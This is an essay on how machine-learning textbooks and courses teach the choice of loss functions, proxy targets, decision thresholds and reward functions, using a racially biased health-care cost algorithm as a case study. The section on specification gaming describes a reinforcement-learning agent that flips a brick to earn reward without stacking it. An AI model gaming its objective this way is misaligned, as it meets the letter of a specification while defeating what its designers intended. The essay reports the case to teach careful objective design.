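# How machine learning courses and textbooks teach the choice of objectives, and what practitioners do afterwards

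## Objectives in machine learning: who chooses them and at which step

Machine learning is a way of building computer programs by fitting them to data rather than writing their rules by hand. For example, a bank that wants to predict which borrowers will repay collects records of old loans. A training procedure then repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model until its predictions match the records about as well as they can. The procedure needs an objective, which is a quantity to make as small or as large as possible. Training adjusts the model only to improve this quantity, so nothing pushes the model towards a goal that the objective leaves out.

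An objective is given if a textbook or employer supplies it as part of the problem, and designed if the learner has to choose it, justify it and check it against a purpose. Specification is the work of turning what people want into a target, a loss or reward, and a test of success. Students can learn to do this in class or on the job, or they may never learn it.

### Training as optimisation

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) introduces prediction with the task of guessing the sex of an abalone, a sea snail, from the number of rings on its shell. Counting the males and females at each ring number gives the rule that makes the fewest mistakes using rings alone, which is to guess male up to 8 rings and female from 9 upwards. The rule still gets many snails wrong because the ring counts of the two sexes overlap heavily.

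"Fewest mistakes" already contains a decision, namely that every mistake counts the same. A loss function puts such decisions into a formula. It takes a prediction ŷ and the true value y and returns a number for how bad the prediction is. Counting mistakes corresponds to a loss of 1 when the two differ and 0 when they agree. The average loss over the whole population is the risk:

R = E[loss(ŷ, y)]

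where E means the average to expect over all the cases the model might meet. Nobody can measure that directly, so training reduces the average loss on the examples to hand and hopes that new cases look similar. *A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk* (2021) found this idea at the centre of influential theoretical textbooks, and often in applied ones too, though in a more supplementary role.

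An evaluation metric is the number people use to judge the finished system, and it may differ from the loss. The developers of a spam filter might train it on a smooth loss that suits the optimiser, then report the percentage of messages it sorts correctly.

The y in the formula is the target variable, the recorded quantity that the model learns to predict. Often nobody has recorded the thing people care about, so practitioners use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes an employer who wants "good" sales staff. Sales figures are easier to measure than how personable someone is, so the hiring problem becomes predicting each applicant's sales.

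Reinforcement learning has no column of correct answers to copy. A program, the agent, acts in an environment such as a game, and after each step a reward function gives it a number, the reward. The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of rewards over time with later ones discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview by Murphy (2024), the designer must choose both the reward function and the discount factor γ to fit the behaviour he or she wants. The discount factor lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. In Murphy's example with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17, so the shorter route is worth more.

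### The chain of decisions

Choosing an objective involves a sequence of decisions about the purpose, target variable, data, loss or reward, evaluation metric and decision threshold. People make all of these decisions, often different people at different steps. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of bank lending to list choices that technical work on fairness tends to take as given.

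The bank's managers first choose the model's purpose, which may be to maximise profit. Someone who objects to that goal will object to a model that serves it well. The managers also decide whom the model will score and what the bank can do with the score. If they allow the bank only to grant or refuse a loan, they have ruled out offering a longer loan at lower interest before anyone opens a dataset, and making the model more accurate won't change that.

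The next step is choosing the target. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) describes how "creditworthiness" becomes the probability of missing a payment, which is one of several possible readings of the word. According to *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026), when the ideal target is unavailable, analysts usually pick one reasonable proxy and evaluate the model as if the proxy were the ideal target. The result of the evaluation can then depend heavily on which proxy they picked.

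The data also reflect past decisions, some of them decades old. A bank knows who repaid only among the people it lent to, so its records don't show whether the people it refused would have repaid. Mitchell and colleagues point out that repayment histories limited to formal institutions understate the record of immigrants who borrowed and repaid informally.

Then someone chooses the loss, if only by accepting a software library's default, and someone chooses the metric. Common metrics add up individual results as if no case affected another and all cases mattered equally. Such a metric gives the same weight to wrongly refusing a loan for a degree as to wrongly refusing one for a holiday home.

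The threshold is where a score becomes an action, and here the mathematics shows plainly how much rides on a human judgement. Hardt and Recht prove that the rule with the lowest risk predicts "yes" whenever

P(yes) / P(no) ≥ [loss(yes, no) − loss(no, no)] / [loss(no, yes) − loss(yes, yes)]

where each probability is the one that holds given the data on the case, and each loss lists the prediction first and the truth second. In one of their examples a rare signal turns up once in a million cases. Saying "no" costs nothing, a false alarm costs 100, and a correct detection earns 1,000,000. The right-hand side comes to 1/10,000, so the best rule declares a signal as soon as its probability passes about one in ten thousand. Had the loss simply counted mistakes, the best rule would have waited for better than even odds. The data and the probabilities are the same in both versions. Only the costs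 changed, and a person wrote those down.

The person who builds a model and the person who acts on its predictions may never meet. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) argues for keeping the two roles distinct, on the ground that unfairness comes from the decision about how to use a prediction, not from the prediction itself. This seems right about the choice of threshold, but the case below suggests that earlier choices can also create unfairness. Practitioners also don't follow the steps in order. Fieldwork by Passi and Barocas and interviews by Guerdan in *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) both found that practitioners reworked the question to fit the data they had.

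### Cost in place of need: a health-care algorithm

American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra help from dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. Places are expensive and limited, so they use commercial software to rank patients. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score roughly 200 million people a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) got unusually full access to one such tool, including its inputs, predictions and objective, and to data on what happened to the patients afterwards. Their main sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

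The chain ran as follows.

- **Purpose:** find the patients who would gain most from the programme. Strictly, that calls for an estimate of what the programme does for each patient. The health systems assumed instead that the neediest would benefit most, which turned the task into plain prediction.
- **Target variable:** total medical spending in the coming year, as a proxy for need.
- **Data:** the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. The developers left race out.
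- **Metric:** accuracy at predicting cost. The Society of Actuaries used the same yardstick when it compared ten widely used algorithms, this one among them.
- **Threshold:** the programme automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for enrolment, and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors for consideration.

The algorithm did well at its objective, predicting cost, and would have passed a check of those predictions for racial bias. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The figures were also close in the top 5% of scores, at $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

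At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer ranking by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. The Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swap raised the Black share at every threshold above the median, so choosing a different threshold in that range would not have closed the gap.

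Patients don't always receive the care they need, so cost is an imperfect measure of need. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably in part because they had poorer access to care and less trust in it. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore rank Black patients as healthier than they are, an error that comes from the choice of target rather than the loss function.

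To test this, the researchers trained three new models that differed only in their target. The table gives each model's results for the patients it placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target used in training | Share of all costs captured | Share of active chronic conditions captured | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
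| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models predict all the outcomes reasonably well, so the choice between them is easy to overlook. Yet the share of Black patients in the high-risk group nearly doubles from one model to another. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company replaced cost with an index that combined cost and health, and kept the rest of the system the same, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

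Cost was a poor target for the algorithm's stated goal of predicting complex health needs, and someone could have pointed this out before training began. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the manufacturer had reasons for choosing it, since saving money was one of the programme's aims and the patients who will cost most might plausibly benefit most. But the evidence they cite shows that these programmes prevent medical crises without lowering costs overall. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) goes further, arguing that a conventional validity check would have accepted cost as a reliable, well-measured quantity, so it was necessary to ask an ethical question about unequal access to care.

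Later steps did little to catch the error. The metric also measured cost, so it could not reveal the problem. Doctors had a chance to catch it because they saw the referred patients' records. But the patients who ended up in the programme were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that drew patients at random from the same risk bands, and the difference was not statistically significant in the study's own test. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

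### Specification gaming

The health-care model predicted what its developers trained it to predict, without exploiting a loophole in the objective. A reinforcement-learning agent can find such loopholes, because it tries out actions to gain reward and can arrive at behaviour that nobody had in mind. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term in its title as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. This is also called reward hacking. A slide from a University of Illinois course on AI gives an example from that work. The programmers wanted an agent to stack a red brick on a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red brick's bottom face. The agent flipped the red brick upside down, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward without stacking the bricks.

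### Four ways to teach an objective

Teaching material can introduce an objective in four ways. It can state the objective without comment, derive it from assumptions (such as an assumed distribution of errors that leads to a particular loss), offer several objectives for the student to choose from, or start with a purpose and have the student design the objective. The text, worked examples and exercises show where a book or course falls on this scale.

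| Treatment | Text | Worked examples | Exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied without comment | States a loss or reward and moves on | Start from the finished formula | Ask for a good score on it |
| Derived from assumptions | Shows which assumptions lead to the formula | Carry out the derivation | Ask for the derivation, or for a new one under changed assumptions |
| Selected from a menu | Lists several objectives and the conditions that suit each | Match one to a type of problem | Ask for a choice from the list, perhaps with a comparison |
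| Designed from a purpose | Begins with what somebody wants | Weigh rival targets or rewards and show how one fails | Give a purpose and no formula, then ask for an objective, reasons and a check |

The three kinds of evidence can disagree within one book. *A Crash Course on Reinforcement Learning* (2021) is a simple case at the "supplied" end. The environment "reveals a reward" with each state and action, and the tutorial's definition doesn't mention who chose that reward. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) also has the environment provide the reward, but adds that the reward's design directly determines what the agent learns. Murphy goes further and says the user defines the reward, but then supplies a reward of 1 at the goal in a small worked example about a corridor of five squares. Similarly, the rare-signal problem in Hardt and Recht shows better than most how costs drive a decision,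 but the problem statement supplies those costs.

Where the evidence conflicts, exercises should weigh most, because they show what a student has to be able to do. If every student would hand in the same objective, the assignment has supplied it, even if the chapter warns at length about bad proxies. An exercise belongs in the "designed" row only if two students could defend different answers and each would have to give reasons. This way of counting can miss teaching that isn't recorded in the notes or problem sets, such as an hour a lecturer spends arguing with a class about what to predict.

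## How supervised-learning textbooks justify loss functions

Supervised learning means training a model on examples labeled with the right answer, such as loans marked "repaid" or "not repaid". Textbooks usually justify a loss function statistically. The writer assumes something about how the data scatter, and a particular loss follows from that assumption. The argument is sound, but it covers only the data, not how much an error harms the people affected. Writers who raise that question tend to answer it themselves.

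### Beginners' lessons

The simplest lessons belong in the "supplied" row of the scale. In FutureLearn's *Loss Functions in Machine Learning*, an online lesson from the University of York, a system guesses from a photograph that a person is 21.3 years old, when the true age is 39.9. The loss is the square of the difference, −18.6, which is 345.96. The last line says that choosing the loss is the reader's job as an engineer, but the lesson gives no advice on how to choose one, apart from a remark that losses vary with the task. Squaring removes the minus sign, so a guess 18.6 years too young counts the same as one 18.6 years too old. The direction of the error would matter a great deal to a shop that used the system to check who may buy alcohol.

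UCSB Library's *Learning* starts from a promising sentence, "Finding the best model means defining 'best'," and then defines the best model as the one with the smallest mean squared error. It usefully warns that outliers strongly affect the fit because the loss grows so quickly with the size of the error. But the exercise asks only what a loss function quantifies, what an example of one is (the answer given is mean squared error), what else it is called, and what happens when a model trains. Learners then move on to predicting what happened to patients in intensive care, and nothing in the exercise has prepared them to ask whether some wrong predictions about those patients are worse than others.

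HSF Training's *Mathematical Foundations*, a beginners' lesson for physicists, lists mean squared error, mean absolute error and "mean-cubed error" as loss functions. Mean-cubed error is a bad choice unless one takes absolute values first, because cubing keeps the sign of an error. A model that always guessed far too high would have a large negative loss, so training would favor it. Students need a way to judge which losses belong on such a list. The lesson says the choice should depend on the dataset, but doesn't mention what the predictions are for.

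Machine Learning Mastery's popular tutorial *Loss and Loss Functions for Training Deep Learning Neural Networks* does say that the loss should reflect what matters to the project and its stakeholders. It quotes a 1999 textbook, *Neural Smithing*, to explain that if we choose badly, "the fault is ours for badly specifying the goal of the search". The tutorial's next heading is "Maximum Likelihood", a common way to choose a loss without considering what matters to stakeholders.

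### From an assumption about noise to a loss

The likelihood of a model is the probability it assigns to the observed data. Maximum likelihood means choosing the model with the highest likelihood. Pirim (2024), in *Loss Functions and Fitting Models*, presents it to students as a recipe for constructing a loss. The first step is to choose a suitable probability distribution for the output. The model then predicts the parameters of that distribution, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the likelihood.

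Suppose the output is a number, such as tomorrow's river level. Assume that the true value y equals the model's prediction f(x) plus random noise, and that the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped) with the same spread σ everywhere. The probability density of one observation is

p(y | x) = [1 / √(2πσ²)] × exp[−(y − f(x))² / 2σ²]

If the n observations are independent, their joint density is the product of n such terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign turns "make this large" into "make this small":

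−log likelihood = Σ (y − f(x))² / 2σ² + (n/2) log(2πσ²)

The second term doesn't involve f, and σ only changes the scale of the first. The most likely f is therefore the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. Meila (2026) justifies least squares this way in *Prediction Concepts*, a University of Waterloo course handout. A course page from EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, also includes a numerical check. The code scatters 60 points around a straight line with Gaussian noise, fits the line by maximum likelihood and by least squares, and prints the two sets of coefficients side by side.

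For a yes-or-no label the natural distribution is the Bernoulli, which is a coin toss with probability p of a 1 and 1 − p of a 0. The same steps give the loss known as cross-entropy:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

When the true label is 1, the log loss is 0.11 for a prediction of 0.9 and 2.30 for a prediction of 0.1. If a fraction q of the cases that look alike to the model have the label 1, and the model predicts p for each of them, the average loss is −[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)]. Its derivative with respect to p is zero exactly when p = q, so the average loss is lowest when the model predicts the true frequency.

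Cross-entropy also has the practical advantage of correcting confident mistakes more strongly than squared error does. A neural network for classification usually computes an unrestricted score and squashes it into the range from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat at both ends. If the true label is 1 and the network outputs 0.01, the slope of the squared error with respect to the score is about 0.02, so training barely corrects the mistake. With cross-entropy the slope is 0.99, about fifty times as steep.

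Anyone who accepts the maximum-likelihood recipe doesn't have to design a loss, because it follows automatically from the chosen distribution. TradingInterview's *Maximum Likelihood and Loss Functions*, written for people applying for jobs in quantitative finance, recommends the derivation as the "honest, impressive answer" to why one would use squared error or cross-entropy. The answer shows that a candidate knows what the model assumes about the data, but a candidate could give it without knowing what the model is for.

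The derivation determines which loss fits a given noise distribution. If the noise follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the Gaussian, the same steps lead to absolute error, so a student who learns the method can derive a new loss when the data change. The derivation doesn't determine how much harm an error does. Errors in a river forecast may well be Gaussian, and so equally likely to be 20 centimetres too high or too low, but for the people living behind the flood barrier, a forecast that is 20 centimetres too low is much worse. No amount of data about river levels would reveal that difference in harm.

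Textbooks do mention other losses, often for technical reasons. *The Cost Function Choice*, a section of the fourth edition of the textbook *Pattern Recognition*, explains that least squares is only one option and that others can work better on particular problems. Large errors dominate the sum of squares, so if one output ranges over thousands and another over fractions, the first outweighs the second. In a reader's notes on Prince's deep-learning textbook, *Chapter 5*, the likelihood recipe and the losses derived from it come first, and robust regression, which limits the influence of outliers, appears under "Other Notes". Researchers seem to have had similar habits. In *On Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks in Classification*, Janocha and Czarnecki observe that people experiment with almost every part of a deep classifier, including its connections and activation functions, and they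 regard the loss as the neglected part.

University of Cambridge lecture notes give students more freedom. When students define a loss for judging predictions on held-out data, they are "free to invent whatever we think is useful for our task". A later section, *Probabilistic deep learning*, introduces maximum likelihood and says it will show that, for simple distributions, this does the same thing as minimising a conventional prediction loss. This is the right order, since students learn that they can choose a loss before they learn a standard way to derive one.

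### Mean, median or quantile

The choice of loss also determines what a prediction means. Suppose a hospital must decide how many beds to prepare for tomorrow's emergency patients, and that 2, 4, 5, 9 and 10 patients are equally likely. Even if the hospital knows this distribution exactly, it still has to choose a single number.

The mean, 6, minimizes the average squared error, E[(ŷ − y)²], because the derivative with respect to ŷ is 2(ŷ − E[y]), which is zero at ŷ = E[y]. Under absolute error, the best prediction is the median, 5. Raising the prediction slightly increases the error for every outcome below it and decreases the error by the same amount for every outcome above it, so these effects balance when half the probability lies on each side.

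Now let each missing bed cost 3 and each spare bed cost 1. Raising the prediction slightly costs 1 for outcomes below it and saves 3 for outcomes above. It pays to keep going until the probability of needing no more than the prepared number reaches 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. The best number is the 0.75 quantile, which here is 9. Statisticians write the corresponding quantile loss as

loss = τ(y − ŷ) if y is above ŷ, and (1 − τ)(ŷ − y) otherwise

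with τ as the chosen quantile. With τ = 0.75 this is the hospital's cost divided by four.

| Beds prepared | Average squared error | Average absolute error | Average cost at 3 per missing bed, 1 per spare bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (median) | 10.2 | **2.6** | 6.2 |
| 6 (mean) | **9.2** | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| 9 (0.75 quantile) | 18.2 | 3.4 | **3.8** |

A request for "a forecast of tomorrow's patients" is therefore incomplete. Three competent forecasters with the same information could answer 5, 6 and 9, and each would be right under a different scoring rule. If the hospital collects the answers first and then decides to score them by absolute error, the forecaster who gave the mean will look worse than the one who gave the median, even though she was just as competent. Forecasters need to know in advance either the scoring rule or which feature of the distribution the client wants.

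*Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* (Bishop, 2006), a textbook for advanced undergraduates and new doctoral students, teaches what several loss functions target. Bishop derives the mean from squared error, then warns that squared error can lead to very poor results when the outcomes cluster around several separate values. For example, if a robot can pass a pillar on the left or the right, the average of the two routes goes through the pillar. He then generalises to the loss |ŷ − y|^q. Setting q = 2 gives the mean, q = 1 gives the median, and letting q shrink towards 0 gives the mode, the most likely value. Every loss in this family is symmetric, so none can penalise a hospital's forecast more for being one bed short than for being one bed over. Bishop's stated reason for going beyond squared error is the shape of the data.

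### Costs and thresholds

Costs come up more readily in classification. Suppose that a miss costs 10, a false alarm costs 1 and correct decisions cost nothing. If the probability of disease is p, acting costs (1 − p) × 1 on average, and not acting costs p × 10. Acting is cheaper when

10p > 1 − p, that is, when p > 1/11, or about 0.09

For a patient with a 0.2 probability of being ill, the average loss is 0.8 with treatment and 2 without it. The doctor should treat the patient, even though the patient is probably healthy and a cut-off of 0.5 would mean no treatment. This is Hardt and Recht's threshold formula with the losses for correct decisions set to zero.

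The example in Bishop is an X-ray that may show cancer. He first describes the consequences of each error. A healthy patient wrongly diagnosed with cancer suffers some distress and needs further investigations, whereas a patient with cancer who gets a clean bill of health may die early for lack of treatment. Then comes the loss matrix:

| | Diagnosed as cancer | Diagnosed as normal |
|---|---|---|
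| Has cancer | 0 | 1000 |
| Is healthy | 1 | 0 |

By the same arithmetic as before, the best rule diagnoses cancer whenever its probability exceeds 1/1001, or about 0.1%.

*Decision theory*, a set of slides for a University of British Columbia machine learning course, also uses cancer as its example, with a choice between surgery and no surgery. Surgery has a loss of 100 for a patient without cancer, 20 for one with lung cancer and 10 for one with breast cancer. Failing to operate has a loss of 50 for either cancer. If lung cancer and no cancer are the only possibilities, surgery has the lower expected loss once the probability of cancer passes 100/130, or about 77%. For breast cancer, the threshold is about 71%.

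The two cancer examples therefore give thresholds of 0.1% for a diagnosis and over 70% for surgery. Part of the gap is reasonable, because a diagnosis leads to more tests and surgery is hard to reverse. But the examples also disagree about which error is worse. In Bishop, a missed cancer is a thousand times worse than a false alarm, while in the slides, a needless operation is twice as bad as an untreated cancer. Someone could defend either table, but a student who only has to find the action with the lowest expected loss never needs to do so.

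The best decision also depends on which actions are available. Bishop discusses a "reject option", in which the system declines to classify a difficult image and leaves it to a human expert. If each referral carries a loss of 0.5 in the 10-to-1 example, referral has a lower expected loss than acting when 1 − p is more than 0.5, and a lower expected loss than not acting when 10p is more than 0.5. The best policy is therefore to refer everyone with a probability between 0.05 and 0.5, including the patient at 0.2, whom the system would otherwise have treated.

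### Where the costs come from

Bishop writes that the decision stage is "generally very simple, even trivial" once one has the probabilities. That is true if the loss matrix is already given. Zhe (2019), in *Bayesian Decision Theory*, teaches the same division into an inference step and a decision step at the University of Utah. The division leaves no obvious place for a third step, working out the loss matrix.

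For a fuller account Bishop refers readers to a statistics textbook by Berger (1985). Statistical decision theory, the tradition to which that book belongs, treats a loss as something to construct from a person's preferences. (Economists usually work with utility, which is the same thing with the sign reversed.) One standard method uses a gamble. Offer a patient a choice between a certain false alarm and a lottery, in which there is a probability π of a missed cancer and otherwise a correct diagnosis. Then vary π until the patient has no preference. At that point the two options have the same expected loss, so

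loss(false alarm) = π × loss(miss)

A patient who settles at π = 0.1 regards a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm. Bishop's matrix implies that a patient would settle at π = 0.001, and one could at least ask actual patients whether they would.

One difficulty with the method is that people are bad at comparing tiny probabilities, so a ratio of 1000 would be much less reliable than a ratio of 10. The patient, the doctor and the insurer may also give different answers, and then somebody has to decide whose preferences count. Some of this uncertainty may have little effect on decisions. Doubling the loss for a miss from 10 to 20 lowers the threshold from 0.091 to 0.048, and the hospital can count the patients whose predicted risk falls between the two. If there are hardly any, it doesn't need to settle the exact ratio.

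Little of this remains in the machine learning material. The UBC slide covers the construction of a loss in one bullet point, "Define a loss function", followed by the instruction to pick the action with the lowest expected loss. Bishop spends a few sentences on the consequences of each error before giving the numbers. Those sentences usefully show the student that the numbers stand for something, but they don't explain why the ratio should be 1000 rather than 50.

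Bishop's book has 431 exercises, graded by difficulty, and six in the first chapter are about choosing a prediction or a class under a loss. In Exercise 1.22, the student is given a matrix in which every mistake has a loss of 1 and must show that the best rule picks the most likely class. In 1.23, the student must find the rule for a general loss matrix, with symbols in place of numbers. In 1.24, rejecting a case has a loss of λ, and the student must relate λ to the rejection threshold. If every mistake has a loss of 1, the system should reject a case when its highest class probability falls below 1 − λ. Exercises 1.25 and 1.26 extend the result about the mean to several outputs, and 1.27 covers the median and the mode.

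All six exercises supply the loss. The closest any of them comes to asking about purpose is the last line of 1.22, which asks for an interpretation of the matrix. A good answer would be that it treats all mistakes as equally bad, and a good teacher could start a discussion from there. But the exercises belong in the "derived" row because they fail the test that two students should be able to defend different answers. The surrounding text goes further, offering material that fits the "menu" row and occasionally approaching the question of purpose.

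### The case for leaving costs until later

Bishop has a good reason for treating the loss matrix as an input. A general textbook can't know whether its reader will go on to screen X-rays or price bonds, but it can teach the reader to estimate probabilities, which are useful whatever the losses are. His example is a financial application in which the losses change from time to time. A firm that has estimated probabilities only needs to move its decision threshold, whereas a model that maps inputs directly to decisions would have to be retrained. A hospital could likewise apply different losses to different patients without retraining. On this view, cross-entropy is a sensible default because the value judgement can wait until someone has the information to make it.

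I think this defence largely works for classification, with some conditions.

The probabilities have to be accurate. If only 5% of the patients the model scores at 0.2 are ill, a threshold of 0.09 will send many of them for treatment they don't need. Somebody also has to carry out the postponed step of choosing a threshold, and software that defaults to 0.5 makes that step easy to skip.

Balancing the training data can also determine how a model's decisions weigh misses against false alarms before anyone has discussed that trade-off. Bishop points out that if 1 in 1,000 X-rays shows cancer, a model that calls every image normal is 99.9% accurate. One remedy is to train on equal numbers of cancer and normal images, but the model's probabilities of cancer are then far too high for the general population. Bishop corrects them by dividing each class's probability by its share of the training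 data, multiplying by its share of the population, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A score of 0.9 from the balanced model becomes about 0.009, and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.001. A developer who balances the data, skips the correction and keeps a cut-off of 0.5 is therefore flagging images with at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of cancer. That is the right policy if a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, which is almost exactly Bishop's ratio, but the developer would have reached it without considering how bad either error is.

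The defence is weaker when the output is a number. For a yes-or-no label, the probability p describes the whole distribution, so any costs can be applied after training. A model trained on squared error predicts only the mean, and the hospital can't get from a mean of 6 to the 9 beds it needs without knowing how the outcomes are spread. If the noise is Gaussian with a constant spread, the hospital can also estimate σ and add 0.67σ to the mean to reach the 0.75 quantile. If the noise is skewed, or wider on some days than others, that correction will be wrong, and the hospital has to model the full distribution or train on the quantile loss instead. Training on the quantile loss requires knowing the costs beforehand.

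Choosing a loss matrix after training can't correct a bad target either. The health-care algorithm predicted spending, and no threshold could have turned those predictions into a measure of need. A general textbook can't choose its readers' targets, but it can present an invented application, as Bishop does with the X-ray, and ask students to fill in a blank loss matrix and defend their entries.

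## How reinforcement-learning textbooks present reward

The standard reinforcement-learning textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* by Sutton and Barto (2018), gives good advice on choosing objectives in its third chapter but leaves any extended discussion to its last. One might expect such textbooks to spend more time on the subject, because an agent has nothing to maximise until someone has written a reward function, whereas a developer can train a classifier first and decide later how bad each mistake is.

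### Reward in the Markov decision process

Textbooks describe a reinforcement-learning task as a Markov decision process, or MDP, which has five parts:

- a set of states, the situations the agent can be in
- a set of actions
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action
- a reward function, which gives a number for each step
- a discount factor γ, which shrinks later rewards

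"Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, regardless of how the agent got there. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and solving the MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected return.

Sutton and Barto use the example of a robot that collects empty drink cans. Its battery is either high or low, and it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go home to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs out, somebody has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3.

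*Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* combines transitions and rewards in one function, p(s′, r | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ and reward r. This is convenient for deriving algorithms, but it mixes quantities that can be measured with ones that someone has to choose. In the book's recycling-robot example, an engineer can measure how often a search drains the battery, but no measurement can establish that a rescue is as bad as losing three cans. The book gives no reason for choosing that number.

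The number can change what the robot should do. Suppose that a successful search finds 2 cans on average and waiting brings 1. Half of all searches on a high battery leave it low, a tenth of searches on a low battery strand the robot, and γ is 0.9. If the robot always recharges when its battery is low, the expected return from a high battery, V, satisfies

V = 2 + 0.9 × (0.5V + 0.5 × 0.9V)

so V is about 13.8, and a low battery is worth 0.9 × 13.8, or 12.4. If a rescue costs c, searching once on a low battery is worth

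0.9 × (2 + 0.9 × 12.4) + 0.1 × (0.9 × 13.8 − c)

which is more than 12.4 when c is below about 6.8. With the book's cost of 3, the robot should keep searching and get stranded now and then. An employee who has to walk across the building to fetch it might put the cost at ten cans, and then the robot should go home to recharge.

Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent can't change at will as part of the environment. This always includes the reward, because it defines the agent's task. That is a sensible rule about the agent, but a student could easily take it to mean that nobody chose the reward, especially as chapter 1 describes rewards as "basically given directly by the environment". In *The Reward Problem*, Mathewson (2024) asks where reward comes from and answers "Humans". In Cart Pole, a classic exercise in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, people decided what counted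 as good balancing and wrote it into the environment's code.

Other notation makes the choice of reward easier to see. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) start with an environment that has no reward and then add a reward function. A student who learns the subject this way at least sees the reward introduced separately from the environment.

Changing the discount factor, γ, can change the best choice, even though it looks like a technical constant. If one option gives a reward of 1 now and another gives 2 a step later, the agent should take the first when γ is below 0.5 and the second when it is above. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a guest lecture at the University of Texas at Austin, Knox works out the effect of common values of γ on a self-driving car that makes ten decisions a second. With γ = 0.99, a reward 23 seconds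 away counts for a tenth of its value, and events a minute away hardly count.

### "What you want it to achieve"

The case for using a single number rests on the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of one number received over time. Sutton and Barto support it with examples. A robot in a maze can receive −1 for every step until it gets out, which encourages it to escape quickly. A walking robot can receive a reward proportional to its forward motion.

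Sutton and Barto's main advice, on page 54 of *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, is that the reward should tell the agent "what you want it to achieve, not how you want it achieved". For example, a chess program should be rewarded for winning, but not for capturing pieces or controlling the centre, since it might otherwise learn to capture pieces while losing the game. They recommend putting knowledge of good tactics in the agent's initial policy or its initial estimates of how good each position is.

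This is sound advice for a designer who already knows what to achieve, but the book's own board games show that deciding what to achieve also involves a choice. The tic-tac-toe example in chapter 1 treats a draw, for the moment, as no better than a loss. In chapter 3, the "natural" rewards for chess are 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Suppose a player can take a certain draw or gamble on a line of play that wins 30% of the time and otherwise loses. If only wins count, the gamble is worth 0.3 and the draw 0, so the player should gamble. With the chess rewards, the gamble is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 and the draw is still worth 0, so the player should take the draw. Both schemes reward only the result of the game, and the right one depends on whether the player needs a win to take the tournament or only half a point.

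Even "winning" may need defining. Mathewson points out that different rule sets for the board game Go can, in rare cases, produce different winners, so the developers of AlphaGo, the program that beat leading professionals, had to pick one that a computer could use to score games.

Two of the chapter's exercises touch on these choices. Exercise 3.1 asks students to devise three tasks and identify the states, actions and rewards in each. Students would surely give different answers, but they don't have to defend their rewards or predict the behaviour those rewards would produce. In Exercise 3.7, a robot receives a reward of 1 for escaping from a maze and 0 otherwise, without discounting, and does not improve. Students must explain why and answer the question "Have you effectively communicated to the agent what you want it to achieve?" The answer is no, because a run that escapes after 20 steps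 and a run that escapes after 20,000 both have a return of 1. Either a reward of −1 per step or discounting would fix the problem. The exercise is good practice in tracing bad behaviour to a bad objective, though the robot's purpose is simple and students are given the faulty reward.

### Three pages in the last chapter

Sutton and Barto return to the subject in section 17.4, "Designing Reward Signals", which takes up a little over three pages (469–472) of a main text that ends on page 478. The section has no exercises, and its chapter covers topics that they describe as beyond the scope of the book. The preface recommends the first ten chapters as the core of a one-semester course, so a lecturer who follows that plan may never reach section 17.4.

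The placement is odd because the section calls reward design "a critical part of any application of reinforcement learning". It explains that a reward has to express the designer's goal and register progress towards it. The goal is easy to express when it is a high score in a well-defined game, but much harder for a household robot with many duties. Progress is hard to register when rewards are sparse, because an agent that rarely earns one may wander for a long time without learning.

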